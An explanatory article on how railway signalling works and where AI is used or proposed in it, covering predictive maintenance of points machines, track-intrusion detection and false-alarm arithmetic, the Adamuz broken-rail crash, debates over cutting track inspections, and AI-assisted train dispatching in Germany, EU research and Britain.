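# AI in rail signalling and other critical infrastructure: human oversight and added risks

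## How railway signalling works and where AI can enter it

Railway signalling is the equipment, rules and staff that keep trains a safe distance apart and off conflicting paths. Railways need it because a train cannot steer around an obstacle, and at speed it usually needs more distance to stop than the driver can see ahead. Signalling equipment is a form of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, unlike office systems that sell tickets or pay staff. Power grids, waterworks and air traffic control also depend on OT. People now use artificial intelligence (AI), or propose to use it, in all of these sectors.

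Proposed uses of AI in railways range from spotting worn equipment to driving trains. But *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written at the rail manufacturer Alstom, reports that the industry currently applies AI only where safety does not depend on it. The reasons come from how signalling works, and a single train passing through a junction illustrates most of them.

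### One train through a junction

When two trains approach a junction, one on a branch line and the other on the main line, the signalling system has to detect where both are. Many lines use track circuits, in which a small electric current runs through the two rails of a section to a relay, an electrically operated switch. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the rails and keep the current from reaching the relay, which then switches to show that the section is occupied. Other lines use axle counters, which are sensors at each end of a section that count axles in and out. The system treats the section as clear only when the two counts match.

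The signaller, the person who sets routes and authorises train movements in an area (called a dispatcher in some countries), normally makes the next step, a request for a route. At Craven Arms in Shropshire, the signaller still works levers in a box beside the line, according to the British investigation report *Near miss between a train and heavy goods vehicle near Craven Arms*. Elsewhere, signallers sit at screens in control centres that cover many junctions, and software makes some of the routine requests based on the timetable.

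The request goes to the interlocking, the safety logic that blocks any combination of signals and points (the movable rails that send a train one way or the other) that could bring trains into conflict. The interlocking checks that the track ahead is clear, that the points are locked in the right position, and that no route already set crosses or joins this one. The check often extends to a stretch of track past the next stop signal, which must be empty in case the train brakes badly and runs too far. The *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) calls this stretch the "overlap". If a route through the junction is already set for the main-line train, the interlocking rejects the request for the branch train, whether a person or a machine made it.

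If the check succeeds, the train gets a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. On a conventional line, a green or yellow signal conveys it. The European Train Control System (ETCS) instead sends movement authorities and speed limits to the cab, and brakes a train that exceeds them. In ETCS Level 1, transponders on the track, called balises, typically pass the authority to a train as it runs over them. In Level 2, the train receives it by radio. The interlocking is not part of ETCS, as the European Commission's *Subsystems and Constituents of the ERTMS* explains, but nearly every ETCS installation takes its route information from one.

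*European Train Control System (ETCS)*, from the German digital rail programme Digitale Schiene Deutschland, describes how Level 2 works. The signal box detects trains, secures the route and sends this information to a Radio Block Centre. The centre combines it with gradients, line speeds and the positions of all trains in its area, then issues an authority to move that no other train shares. An onboard computer uses this authority and the train's length and braking distance to calculate the safe speed at every point along the route. Britain is at an early stage of moving to in-cab signalling. Network Rail's *East Coast digital milestone signals a new era* (2026) reports its first use for services on the East Coast Main Line, between Welwyn and Hitchin.

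The driver follows the permitted speed shown on a display. If the train goes too fast, ETCS cuts the power and can apply the brakes; if the train passes the end of its authority, ETCS applies the emergency brake immediately. Most British main lines still have a cheaper safeguard, the Train Protection and Warning System, which acts at higher-risk signals and certain speed restrictions. It removed about 85% of the main-line risk from trains passing red signals, according to estimates in *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a review by Britain's rail safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). Automatic braking depends on accurate data. ORR warns that if staff enter data that overstate a train's braking ability, ETCS cannot supervise its speed and stopping points safely.

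Equipment can usually override an ordinary mistake by the signaller or the driver, but some decisions have no such protection. At Hockham Road in 2016, a shift supervisor missed an approaching train and gave a tractor driver permission to cross the line, and the two collided. No interlocking could block the spoken permission. If AI gives bad advice about a route, the interlocking can block it, but there may be no such check on bad advice about whether to let someone walk or drive across the track.

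### Failing to a safe state

Conventional signalling is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, by rules that engineers wrote down and can check. Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues, in *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies*, describe an industry accustomed to software with "fully predictable, explainable and verifiable behaviour". Its equipment is also fail-safe. The 2024 draft of the European signalling standard EN 50129, CENELEC's *Railway Application*, defines this as the ability to enter or stay in a safe state when something fails. A safe state removes the main hazard, which for a railway generally means that all trains stop. In a track circuit, for example, if the power fails or a wire breaks, the relay drops as it would for a train, and the signals protecting that section show red.

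Computers need more elaborate safeguards, because a faulty processor could in principle output anything. One common design runs two units and acts only when they agree. *A new modeling approach to the safety evaluation of N-modular redundant computer* (2013) concludes that, in this design, a single faulty unit cannot produce a dangerous output unless the logic that excludes it also fails or the other unit makes the same mistake.

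ERA's definition of fail-safe covers only *expected* failures. *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield* (2023), another British investigation report, describes a failure that the signalling did not catch. During track work the night before, staff had disconnected and reconnected a signal's cable, and the wires for its red and yellow lights ended up crossed. The signal showed the wrong colours, and a second train entered an occupied section. Its driver, travelling at about 20 mph, saw the tail lights of the train ahead and stopped about 75 metres short of it.

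Engineers call this a wrong-side failure, which ERA's earlier *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2014) defines as an equipment failure "tending to cause danger to rail traffic". ORR now considers these failures the main signalling risk, because a single one can let several trains continue towards danger. It also suspects that some go unreported. At many signal boxes, the signaller will notice that a track circuit has failed to detect a train only if they are looking at the right part of a panel at the right moment.

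Stopping trains has its own dangers. Passengers on a stranded train may wait for hours without cooling, heating or working toilets, and anyone who climbs down onto the track faces live rails and trains on neighbouring lines. To get traffic moving again, railways use degraded working, in which a signaller may, for instance, authorise a driver by radio to pass a red signal slowly. ETCS has a mode for such cases, "staff responsible", in which the driver takes full responsibility for the movement and the equipment imposes a speed limit. ORR points out that these procedures have few engineering controls and depend on staff following the process and communicating well. An AI detector that often stopped trains for no reason would therefore add risk as well as delay, because staff would have to use these procedures more often.

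### Safety functions and integrity levels

Much railway equipment has no part in preventing collisions. CENELEC defines a safety function as one "whose sole purpose is to ensure safety", which describes the interlocking's checks and ETCS's automatic braking. Software that chooses which train goes first at a junction directly affects only punctuality, because a poor choice leaves a train waiting at a red signal. Bad traffic advice can still cause harm indirectly by adding to the signaller's workload in a busy hour. ORR lists mistaken permissions to cross the railway among the errors that overload can cause.

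Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 for how rarely a function may fail dangerously, with 4 the strictest. The table below takes its rates from Lefebvre Renard and colleagues and converts them to years of continuous running. The examples come from their account of the Copenhagen Metro and from the trade outlet Railway-News' *What is Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*

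| SIL | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour, per function | Roughly one failure in | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to just under 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years | Main-line signalling; Copenhagen Metro interlocking |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to just under 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years | Copenhagen Metro door control |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years | Automatic driving, usually under protection with a higher SIL |
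| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years | Train CCTV; speed indicator |

The SIL 4 band is long established. The 2013 paper on two-unit computers quotes the same figures from an earlier edition of EN 50129. A new edition appeared in May 2026. Its British version, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), lists the main technical changes, which are to matters such as testing, software tools and cybersecurity, and does not mention the bands among them. The 2018 edition remains available in Britain until 31 May 2029.

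These rates suit random failures, such as a component wearing out. For design mistakes, the standard prescribes working methods instead, because a wrong rule gives the wrong answer every time its conditions arise. AI models fit this scheme badly. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put their typical target accuracy at 80–99%. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, while a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour, so the two are not directly comparable, but a rough calculation shows the gap. A camera system that judged the track once a second with 99% accuracy would be wrong about 36 times an hour. If one in a thousand of those errors endangered a train, the rate would still be more than three million times the SIL 4 limit. A far better model would narrow the gap, but nobody could show by track testing alone, in any practical time, that it had closed.

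### Machine learning and ordinary automation

The Alstom engineers use a broad international definition, under which an AI system is an engineered system that generates outputs such as "content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. Most current proposals for AI in railways involve machine learning. Engineers collect examples, such as thousands of photographs of intact and cracked rails, rather than writing the rules themselves, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the known answers. For a new photograph, the model typically outputs a score, such as a 93% likelihood of a crack, and someone has to choose the score at which the railway acts.

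Railways have automated a great deal without AI. An interlocking follows written logic, timetable software requests routes by written priorities, and ETCS calculates braking from physical formulas. Driverless metros ran for decades on the same kind of engineering. Some older AI was also rule-based. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite a 1991 expert system for interlocking as an example of a model that people can read and audit.

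If engineers freeze an AI model after training, it can be deterministic like the older systems, giving the same answer to the same photograph every time. But unlike with the older systems, engineers have no readable rule to check against every case. They can test the model on many photographs, but a slightly different one, with rain on the lens or a shadow across the rail, may produce a different answer for reasons nobody can trace.

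### Two forms of human oversight

When a railway cannot fully check a model, the usual proposal is to keep a person in charge of it, which can mean two different arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect, so the software suggests holding the branch train and holds it only if the signaller accepts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so the software holds the branch train unless the signaller stops it.

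Having a human in the loop differs most from having one on the loop when the person does nothing. If a signaller in the loop is distracted, the AI's suggestion waits for approval and causes delay, whereas on the loop the action goes ahead, right or wrong. Approval can also become a reflex, so requiring it doesn't guarantee that the signaller has judged the suggestion. ETCS braking fits neither arrangement, because the system supervises the driver and brakes without waiting for a human decision, which would take too long.

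### Where AI can enter

AI can enter the control chain at five places. The times below are rough orders of magnitude for an ordinary case.

| Entry point | What the AI would do | Who stands there | Time to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Find defects and predict failures in track, trains and equipment | Maintenance engineer or inspector | Hours to weeks |
| Traffic decisions | Suggest or set the order and routes of trains | Signaller or traffic controller | Seconds to minutes |
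| Driving | Control the train or watch for obstacles | Driver, or remote staff if the cab is empty | Seconds |
| Safety logic | Decide whether a movement is safe | Engineers and independent assessors, before it enters service | None once trains are running |
| Design work | Draft or check plans, signalling data and safety documents | Designer, checker and tester | Days to months |

AI errors are easiest to catch in monitoring, where maintenance staff can compare a prediction with the equipment itself. Researchers have proposed using neural networks, a common type of machine-learning model, to predict faults in track circuits and in the motors that move points. Safety logic is the hardest case because no one reviews its decisions while trains run. Seisenberger and colleagues judge that the existing CENELEC standards do not in general allow AI-based systems to be certified. They suggest surrounding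 learned components with a "safety shield" that enforces the required guarantees during operation.

Signalling design happens long before any train moves, but a design error can end up in the interlocking. The British report *Special Investigation* describes one case. An industry inquiry under Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, reported in 2009 that the data for one signal's route omitted the relevant axle counter sections. The equipment could therefore work as programmed and still control the signal without accounting for a train standing in those sections. The omission got through design, checking and testing, all carried out by a main contractor. If an AI tool drafted signalling data, catching its mistakes would depend on the same kinds of check.

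## Watching tracks, trains and equipment

Railways mostly use AI to find problems in data from sensors or cameras. A person then decides whether to send a repair team, slow the trains or do nothing. *AI in rail*, the law firm Ashurst's account of talks with British industry leaders in late 2024, describes the tools in use as mostly advisory, "with a human firmly in the loop (at present)". Its main example is predictive maintenance, repairing equipment when data suggest it will soon fail instead of at fixed intervals or after a breakdown.

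### Predicting a points failure

A points machine is the motor and mechanism that moves a set of points and locks them in place. If it fails, the interlocking does not allow the route to be set, which usually causes a delay. There is often time to act before it fails. *Degradation Detection Method for Railway Point Machines* (2018) describes a series of worsening states between normal operation and complete failure. For example, stiff moving parts make the motor work harder, which changes its power use.

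The first step is to measure that power. *Performance Degradation Assessment for Electrical Machines Based on SOM and Hybrid DHMM* (2018) describes equipment on a Siemens points machine that uses a relay to detect when each movement starts and ends. During the movement, the equipment samples the current and voltage 25 times a second and calculates the power as P = U · I · cos θ, where U is the voltage, I is the current and θ is the phase angle between them. A six-second movement would give a curve of 150 readings.

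Software then examines the shape of the curve. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (Ci, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Alstom that does this. A healthy curve peaks as the blade (the movable rail) starts to move, levels off while it travels, and peaks again when it arrives. Obstacles, friction, power supply problems and misaligned parts distort that shape. Older systems raise an alarm when a reading crosses a fixed limit, and are often inaccurate. The Alstom team instead trained a neural network on curves from a laboratory bench, where they knew the cause of each fault. For one type of machine, they had 1,110 movements, 754 of them faulty.

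The software also gives a measure of confidence by listing every diagnosis it cannot rule out for a new curve. It rules diagnoses out using labelled curves that the team kept out of training. If engineers choose a confidence level of 90%, the list will include the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time over many movements. That does not make any single diagnosis 90% certain, and the guarantee holds only while new curves resemble the ones kept out of training. The maintenance engineer sees the list beside the raw curve and decides whether to send someone and what they should look for.

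The team ran the model on 28 machines of this type on a working metro for 121 days. It flagged 178 of 58,407 movements, about one in 330, and experts confirmed all 178 as genuine anomalies. Two standard measures show how much this result proves:

- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are real, or real alarms ÷ all alarms.
- **Recall** is the share of real faults that raise an alarm, or faults caught ÷ all faults.

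All 178 movements that the model flagged on the metro were real anomalies, a precision of 100%. Recall is unknown, because nobody had labelled the other 58,229 movements as healthy or faulty. Ci and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in a second field test, on another type of machine, writing that "we cannot know if an anomaly exists that we are not detecting". Their only figure for missed faults on the metro's type of machine comes from bench tests, where the model missed 0.12%, which would be about one of the 754 faulty movements. They also don't report how many of the 178 anomalies would have become failures, or how soon, so the metro trial is better evidence of early diagnosis than of prediction.

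### Detecting people and objects on the line

If the model misses a fault in a points machine, the interlocking still protects the trains. It does not protect a person on the track, because track circuits do not detect people and the signals can stay green. In Britain, control rooms mostly learn of trespassers from railway workers, the public or staff watching CCTV, according to Plisner's *How AI is improving safety on the UK network*. One control room often covers hundreds of miles of track.

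An automated system searches each camera image for objects in an area where nobody should be, and sorts them into types so that it can ignore a passing train. Many systems add radar, which sends out radio waves and measures the reflections. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of the research, reports field tests in which radar detected more obstacles than cameras, especially at a distance. Radar also works better in darkness and bad weather. It is worse at telling two nearby objects apart, but this rarely matters when either one is a reason to stop a train. The software combines the camera and radar data, and if the result passes a set threshold, it sounds an alarm and shows a controller the live picture. The controller then decides whether to stop trains, send staff or dismiss the alarm.

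London's Docklands Light Railway uses a camera-only version. Its trains have no drivers to look out for people, and its controllers cannot watch all 1,400 cameras at once. A first trial at Limehouse station used old analogue cameras and produced many false alarms. At Custom House, engineers connected eight existing digital cameras and spent several months tuning the software before showing controllers its output. The railway's technical interface manager told Plisner that the tuning had removed "the vast majority of the false alarms", and that even a five-second video delay would be too long. Keolis, whose joint venture runs the railway, says the system can identify objects on the track without mistaking trains for them. Neither account includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

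Network Rail's *AI cameras drive down Dingwall trespass but safety message remains* (2026) credits cameras at two Scottish level crossings with reducing trespass, but this does not show how many trespassers the cameras missed. On the East Coast Main Line, a trial system that detects deer and scares them off with sound has turned back nearly 6,000 deer. It needs no human approval because a false alarm only produces a burst of noise on an empty embankment.

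China has a far larger system. 安 (2026), in *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作*, reports an August 2026 briefing by Liu Yan, an official at the National Railway Administration. Liu said that 56,000 cameras were connected along the country's high-speed lines, at places such as tunnel entrances and bridge ends, and that AI analysed video and radar together to find people and objects on the track. By April 2026 the railway had handled nearly 310,000 valid alarms. That shows heavy use, but calculating precision would also require the number of false alarms, and calculating recall would require the number of intrusions that raised no alarm.

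### How false alarms add up

False alarms that seem rare at one camera can overwhelm a control room that receives them from thousands. Assume, since China has given no figure, that each camera produces one false alarm every 100 days:

56,000 cameras × 1/100 per day = 560 false alarms a day

That is about 23 false alarms an hour. Checking them at two minutes each would take nearly 19 hours of staff time a day. At the same assumed rate, the eight cameras at Custom House would give one false alarm about every 12 days, and all 1,400 cameras on the Docklands Light Railway would give 14 a day. A trial that satisfies controllers at one station therefore doesn't show that the whole network could use the same settings.

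The assumed rate is also hard to achieve. A camera that analyses one image a second processes 8.64 million images in 100 days, and only one of them could raise a false alarm. Engineers can get closer to this rate by requiring an object to appear in several consecutive images or to be detected by a second sensor.

Precision depends on how common real intrusions are, as well as on the software. If China's 310,000 valid alarms came over one year, they averaged about 850 a day, and with 560 false alarms a day, precision was 60%. If they came over three years, they averaged about 280 a day, and precision was 34%. On a quiet line with one real intrusion a month, nearly every alarm could be false even with excellent software, and controllers would have good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

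A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real hazards. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) measured this trade-off on a prototype. An infrared motion sensor alone caught every intrusion but also reacted to almost every disturbance around it. A second version required an ultrasonic distance sensor to confirm each detection. A third combined the two readings into a single confidence score, so that a strong signal from one sensor could make up for a weak signal from the other. The precision figures below are calculated from the reported counts.

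| Rule for raising an alarm | Intrusions caught, of 40 | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared sensor alone | 40 | 39 | 51% | 100% |
| Both sensors must agree | 34 | 0 | 100% | 85% |
| Combined confidence score | 38 | 0 | 100% | 95% |

Requiring agreement removed all 39 false alarms but missed six intrusions. On a network with 1,000 real intrusions a year, the same recall would mean 150 misses. The combined score recovered four of the six with no apparent increase in false alarms, so better analysis can improve both measures at once. But the trial was very small. A system with no false alarms in 40 chances could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of about 7%, which would make it useless on a camera that makes a judgement every second.

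Researchers disagree about whether avoiding false alarms or missed detections should come first. The prototype's designers call suppressing false alarms critical for railway safety, while the level-crossing survey describes a high detection rate as often more important. The right priority depends partly on what happens after an alarm. If a controller can dismiss a false alarm in seconds by looking at a picture, a railway can tolerate quite a few. But if each alarm stops a train, false alarms bring the risks of degraded working, and the railway would need much higher precision.

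### The broken rail at Adamuz

Few railways publish how many hazards their monitoring misses. Spain has done so for broken rails, but its figures are for ordinary track circuits, which don't use AI. *Track Component Failure Detection Using Data Analytics over existing STDS Track Circuit* (2025) explains that these circuits can reveal a broken rail because the break may interrupt their current. Adif, which manages Spain's rail infrastructure, acknowledged 44 clean breaks on high-speed lines since 2017, according to Alba (2026) in *Investigadores del accidente de Adamuz concluyen que no hay un sistema que*. Track circuits detected 18 of them, a recall of 41%.

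On 18 January 2026, a high-speed train derailed at Adamuz in Andalusia and hit another coming the other way, killing 46 people. The Civil Guard, the police force investigating the crash, found that the rail had probably broken at 9:46 pm the evening before (Blasco and Blackburn, 2026, *Railway track broke day before train accident that killed 46*). At that moment, the voltage in the track circuit fell from 2 volts to 1.5, according to Ara's *The Adamuz track broke 22 hours before the accident*. A maintenance system recorded the drop, but the signalling raised alerts only at 0.78 volts. The Civil Guard said that no automatic warnings had been set up for smaller changes because such warnings were unreliable. Nineteen drivers passed over the section in the next 22 hours, and only one noticed a jolt.

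With hindsight, a threshold of 1.6 volts looks better. Adif replied that such a drop can have several causes besides a break, so a threshold that caught this one might also have stopped trains for many harmless changes. Changing the threshold might not have been a reliable fix either. The Civil Guard concluded in November that the line's configuration prevented detection of a break in the outer rail, where this one occurred (Alba, 2026, *La Guardia Civil señala que Adif sabía desde 1992 que su sistema*).

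The Adamuz crash is still a strong argument for continuous monitoring. Even if inspectors had walked the line twice a week, at even intervals, the chance of a visit during those 22 hours would have been only about one in four. According to El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una* (2026), Spain's accident investigators have recommended measures to detect rail breaks in the time between one train and the next. Machine learning might help because it can use the pattern of a voltage over time, including how long a drop lasts, whereas a fixed threshold uses only the drop's size. Alstom's work on track circuits already applies machine learning to voltage and current to identify failing components, but nobody has shown that such a model would have recognised the break at Adamuz.

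### When monitoring replaces inspection

An advisory tool adds a check as long as staff carry on with their existing inspections. If the tool misses a cracked rail, an inspector may still find it. But monitoring costs money, and much of its appeal is that it can save on inspections, which are slow and expose staff to passing trains. Once a railway cuts inspections because of the tool, there may be no second check for the faults it misses.

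In a hypothetical example, inspectors find 60% of one kind of defect before it causes harm, a model finds 90%, and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.1, or 4% of the defects. If the railway stops the inspections, it misses 10%, two and a half times as many, although the model performs as well as before. For a kind of defect that the model cannot detect, the share missed rises from 40% to 100%. Safety then depends on the share of defects the model finds, even if the railway still describes the model as advisory.

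Network Rail uses machine learning to sort defects found by its track inspection train into high, medium and low risk, and staff deal quickly with the higher-risk ones. Staff used to take weeks to analyse this data, so serious defects now get attention sooner. But a serious defect that the software ranks as low risk may wait longer than it would have if staff had worked through the defects in order. Staff who have learned to trust the ranking may also check it less carefully, a tendency called automation bias.

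In the United States, the railways' trade association asked to reduce visual track inspections from twice a week to twice a month in exchange for adding monthly automated runs that measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails and their alignment. This technology need not involve machine learning, but it raises the same question about inspections. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025), the national safety regulator, allowed a reduction to once a week for five years. A qualified person must review the measurements, and staff must verify every defect on site. Railways must protect trains from the most serious defects as soon as the reviewer confirms them, and from the rest within 24 hours. If the runs find more than two defects per 100 miles, or more than 0.1 of the most serious kind, railways must resume twice-weekly inspections until the numbers fall.

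These limits count only defects in geometry. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), senators opposed to the request accept that automated systems are better at finding those defects, but point out that inspectors also look for 17 other kinds of problem, including broken ties (the beams under the rails), missing spikes and obstructions. A line with excellent geometry could therefore have a growing number of broken ties without triggering a return to the second weekly inspection. The remaining weekly inspection might still find them, and the regulator can suspend the arrangement if track faults cause derailments.

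The track workers' union says that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that the other 74% need a human, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). The union has jobs to protect, and its figures don't measure derailment risk, since some defects are far more dangerous than others. It wants more frequent automated runs, but with no cut in visual inspections. The freight railway Norfolk Southern replies that the technology finds defects that routine visual inspections might miss, and the US Department of Transportation makes the same case in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025). Both sides can be right, because the two methods are good at finding different defects.

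Evidence on whether railways can safely give up some visual inspections is still limited. The regulator concluded that earlier trials of automated measurement showed potential safety benefits, but several of the railways involved never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum. The same problem affects the new programme. Four trains derailed just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after Norfolk Southern gained permission to inspect that track less often. The company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced inspections in the region, so those derailments are not evidence of what happens when a railway does. Leffler reports in *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* that CSX, another freight railway, planned to start using the permission on parts of its network in July 2026. The Federal Railroad Administration will review the first year's results before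 it considers any further cut.

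## Advising signallers on the order and routes of trains

When equipment fails or a train runs late, trains can no longer all keep to the timetable, so staff have to decide which train goes first at each junction, where fast trains pass slow ones and which trains to cancel. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) say in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* that staff must decide within minutes in an emergency but may have up to a few hours for problems they can foresee.

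### The rescheduling problem

The usual aim is to minimise total delay, with some trains counting for more than others:

minimise Σ wᵢ × max(0, aᵢ − sᵢ)

For each train i, aᵢ is its arrival time, sᵢ is its scheduled arrival time, and wᵢ is a weight for its priority. An early arrival counts as zero delay. A cancelled train has no arrival time, so it needs a separate penalty, or cancelling every train would score best.

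The plan must also respect limits. Under the track-occupation limit, a train can enter a section only after the previous one has left. Headway is the minimum time h between two trains at the same point. If trains i and j pass that point at times tᵢ and tⱼ, then:

tⱼ ≥ tᵢ + h  or  tᵢ ≥ tⱼ + h

Setting the order of trains means deciding which goes first. In a made-up example, an express on the main line and a stopping train from a branch meet at a junction and share one track to the next station. The express takes 5 minutes over the shared track and the stopping train takes 9. They must be at least 2 minutes apart at both the junction and the station. The timetable has the express at the junction at 10:00 and the station at 10:05, and the stopping train at the junction at 10:02 and the station at 10:11, but today the express is 5 minutes late.

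| Order | Express arrives | Stopping train arrives | Total delay | Total if express delay counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express first | 10:10 (5 late) | 10:16 (5 late) | 10 min | 15 |
| Stopping train first | 10:13 (8 late) | 10:11 (on time) | 8 min | 16 |

The stopping train should go first if a minute of delay counts the same for both trains, but the express should go first if a minute of its delay counts double. The order changes when the express's weight passes 5/3. An algorithm cannot determine whether the weight should be above or below 5/3, because that is a policy choice about whose time matters more.

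A person can solve this example on paper, but the number of options grows quickly with more trains and junctions. If five trains approach on each line and none can overtake before the junction, there are 252 possible orders. Five such junctions in a row, with independent choices at each, would give about a trillion combinations.

### Automatic route setting

British control centres have used automatic route setting to handle simple cases since the 1980s. The software follows each train's position, looks up its route in the timetable and requests that route from the interlocking as the train approaches. When two trains need the same junction, the software applies written rules, which may be based on timetable order, the type of train and the likely delay from each choice. The signaller can switch the software off for one train or a whole area and set routes by hand.

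These rules work best when trains are running close to the timetable. They generally deal with conflicts one at a time, so the best choice at one junction may cause a worse conflict at the next. After a serious disruption, the signaller has to enter a new plan or take over, and much of the work returns to them at the busiest time. The newer tools are meant to help with that work.

### Optimisation in Germany

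The most developed example with published results is ADA-PMB, an assistant that the German infrastructure manager DB InfraGO first piloted on Berlin's suburban railway in 2020. On busy German lines, a traffic controller plans the order of trains over a long stretch, and a signaller carries out the plan in a smaller area and is responsible for safety there.

Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, describe how it produces advice:

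1. It takes a snapshot of train positions, closed tracks and the routes that the interlocking has already set.
2. It lists the routes and speed profiles that each train could follow, typically for the next 20 minutes.
3. A commercial solver searches for the combination with the least weighted delay at passenger stops, subject to the limits on track use. It has 60 seconds.
4. The software compares the result with the current traffic, which has moved on since the snapshot, and turns it into advice such as "let train 567 overtake train 1234".

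The solver also calculates a bound, a level of delay that no plan could beat. ADA-PMB uses a plan only if the solver has proved that it is within 10% of the optimum. If the best plan found has 100 minutes of weighted delay, the solver must have shown that no plan could have less than about 90. This guarantee applies only to the solver's model of the railway. If a track closed ten minutes ago and the model doesn't yet include the closure, a plan that meets the 10% limit may still send trains over that track.

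Machine learning has a small part in this. A model trained on past solutions suggests speed profiles to the solver as starting hints. Richta (2025), who heads the team, says this improves performance by up to about 10%. A bad hint can waste time, but the solver doesn't have to follow it. Zieger and Richta rejected machine learning as the main method because its choices are hard to explain. DB InfraGO belongs to the same group as Germany's largest train operator and must treat that operator's competitors equally. The regulator checks the tool for bias towards the group's own trains, according to Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*.

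Richta reports one measurement of advice on the order in which trains should merge around Frankfurt. Staff followed the advice 7,183 times out of 10,231, or about 70% of the time. When they followed it, trains did about 100 seconds better against the timetable on average, but the effect varied a lot between locations and was weak at Frankfurt's main station.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't come from a controlled trial. Staff chose which advice to ignore, and if they ignored it mostly in difficult situations, those trains might have lost time in any order. An experiment that showed the advice in randomly chosen hours and hid it in others would show whether the advice or the difficulty of the situations explains the result. The result also seems to predate the start of several later pilots, since Richta and Deutsch (2024) presented the same figures, 70% and 100 seconds, in *KI in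 der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn*.

By November 2025, ADA-PMB was in use in four regions. Its advice appeared in a separate window, so a controller had to read it, find the trains on the main screen, decide whether the advice was good and telephone the signaller. Zieger and Richta say the advice therefore goes unused "especially in major stress situations with high conflict density", which are the situations the system was designed for. DB InfraGO planned to move the advice onto the main screen by December 2026 and to replace most of the calls with digital messages by the end of 2027.

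### Reinforcement learning in Flatland

Optimisation runs a new search for each situation. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model in advance, by testing actions in a simulator and adjusting the model to favour those that score higher. The trained model can choose an action quickly, but there is no proof of how far its choice is from the best one.

Much of the railway research uses Flatland, an open-source simulator that represents a network as a grid of cells. At each step, a train can move forward, turn left or right, stop, or carry on as before. Trains break down at random. Trains that block one another so that none can ever move are in deadlock.

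In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) trained one model to decide when each train should enter the network and another to choose its path afterwards. They separated these decisions because each train departs only once but needs many routing decisions, so a single model gets little practice at departures. A planner created training examples by simulating many possible futures and picking promising actions. The team discarded examples from trains that never reached their destination and trained the models to copy the planner's choices in the rest.

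The team tested the system on five levels of difficulty, ranging from 7 to 80 trains, with 50 random runs at each. They compared it with four baselines: a greedy method in which every train takes the shortest route, two rule-based planners and an earlier reinforcement learning system. With 7 or 10 trains, most methods did about equally well, and one of the rule-based planners got the most trains to their destinations. The new system did better than the baselines in heavier traffic. With 80 trains, it got about half to their destinations, nearly twice as many as the baselines did, and no more than four on average ended up in deadlock.

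Only half the trains arrived, which would be a very poor result on a real railway, but the researchers had deliberately overloaded the test. They ran every train at the same speed, which raised the peak number active at once from about 46 to 64. This also put two of the baselines at a disadvantage, because they were designed for mixed speeds. The new system avoided deadlock partly by holding trains back until it was too late for them to finish. It was designed to maximise arrivals rather than minimise delay, and the researchers assumed perfect communication and no shortage of staff or trains.

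The study was part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for railways, power grids and air traffic that studies arrangements from full human control to full AI control. In its railway case, an AI assistant may suggest new schedules or check a person's ideas, or a highly automated system may detect problems and carry out its own solutions. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the EU's account of the project up to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and upgrades to Flatland. The work is still done in simulators, including the 80-train study, in which staff of Swiss Federal Railways took part.

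Germany is also exploring this method. Richta and Deutsch describe KI Dispo, a reinforcement learning tool that shows train company staff the effects of a decision up to an hour ahead and leaves the decision to them. Richta and Deutsch give measured results for ADA-PMB but none for KI Dispo. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) presents research on models that would write detailed schedules for planning and live control.

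### Britain's action plan

Britain is at an earlier stage. In April 2026 GBRX, a technology body that Network Rail set up in 2025, launched the industry's first joint AI action plan. The plan's early projects, called pathfinders, are meant to test AI in real operations (ORR, 2026). Rail Engineer's *GBRX launches its rail industry AI plan* lists network operations and network planning among the seven pathfinder areas.

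The pathfinder closest to the rescheduling problem is "train service recovery", which will use AI to predict the knock-on effects of a disruption and find better ways to recover, according to Network Rail's *Railway sets course for AI on journey to Great British Railways* (2026). Another pathfinder turns the free text of control-centre incident logs into searchable data, according to Oliver's *The GBRX AI in Rail Industry Action Plan* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells such software. A mistake in that data could mislead staff who study past incidents, but it would not directly affect train movements.

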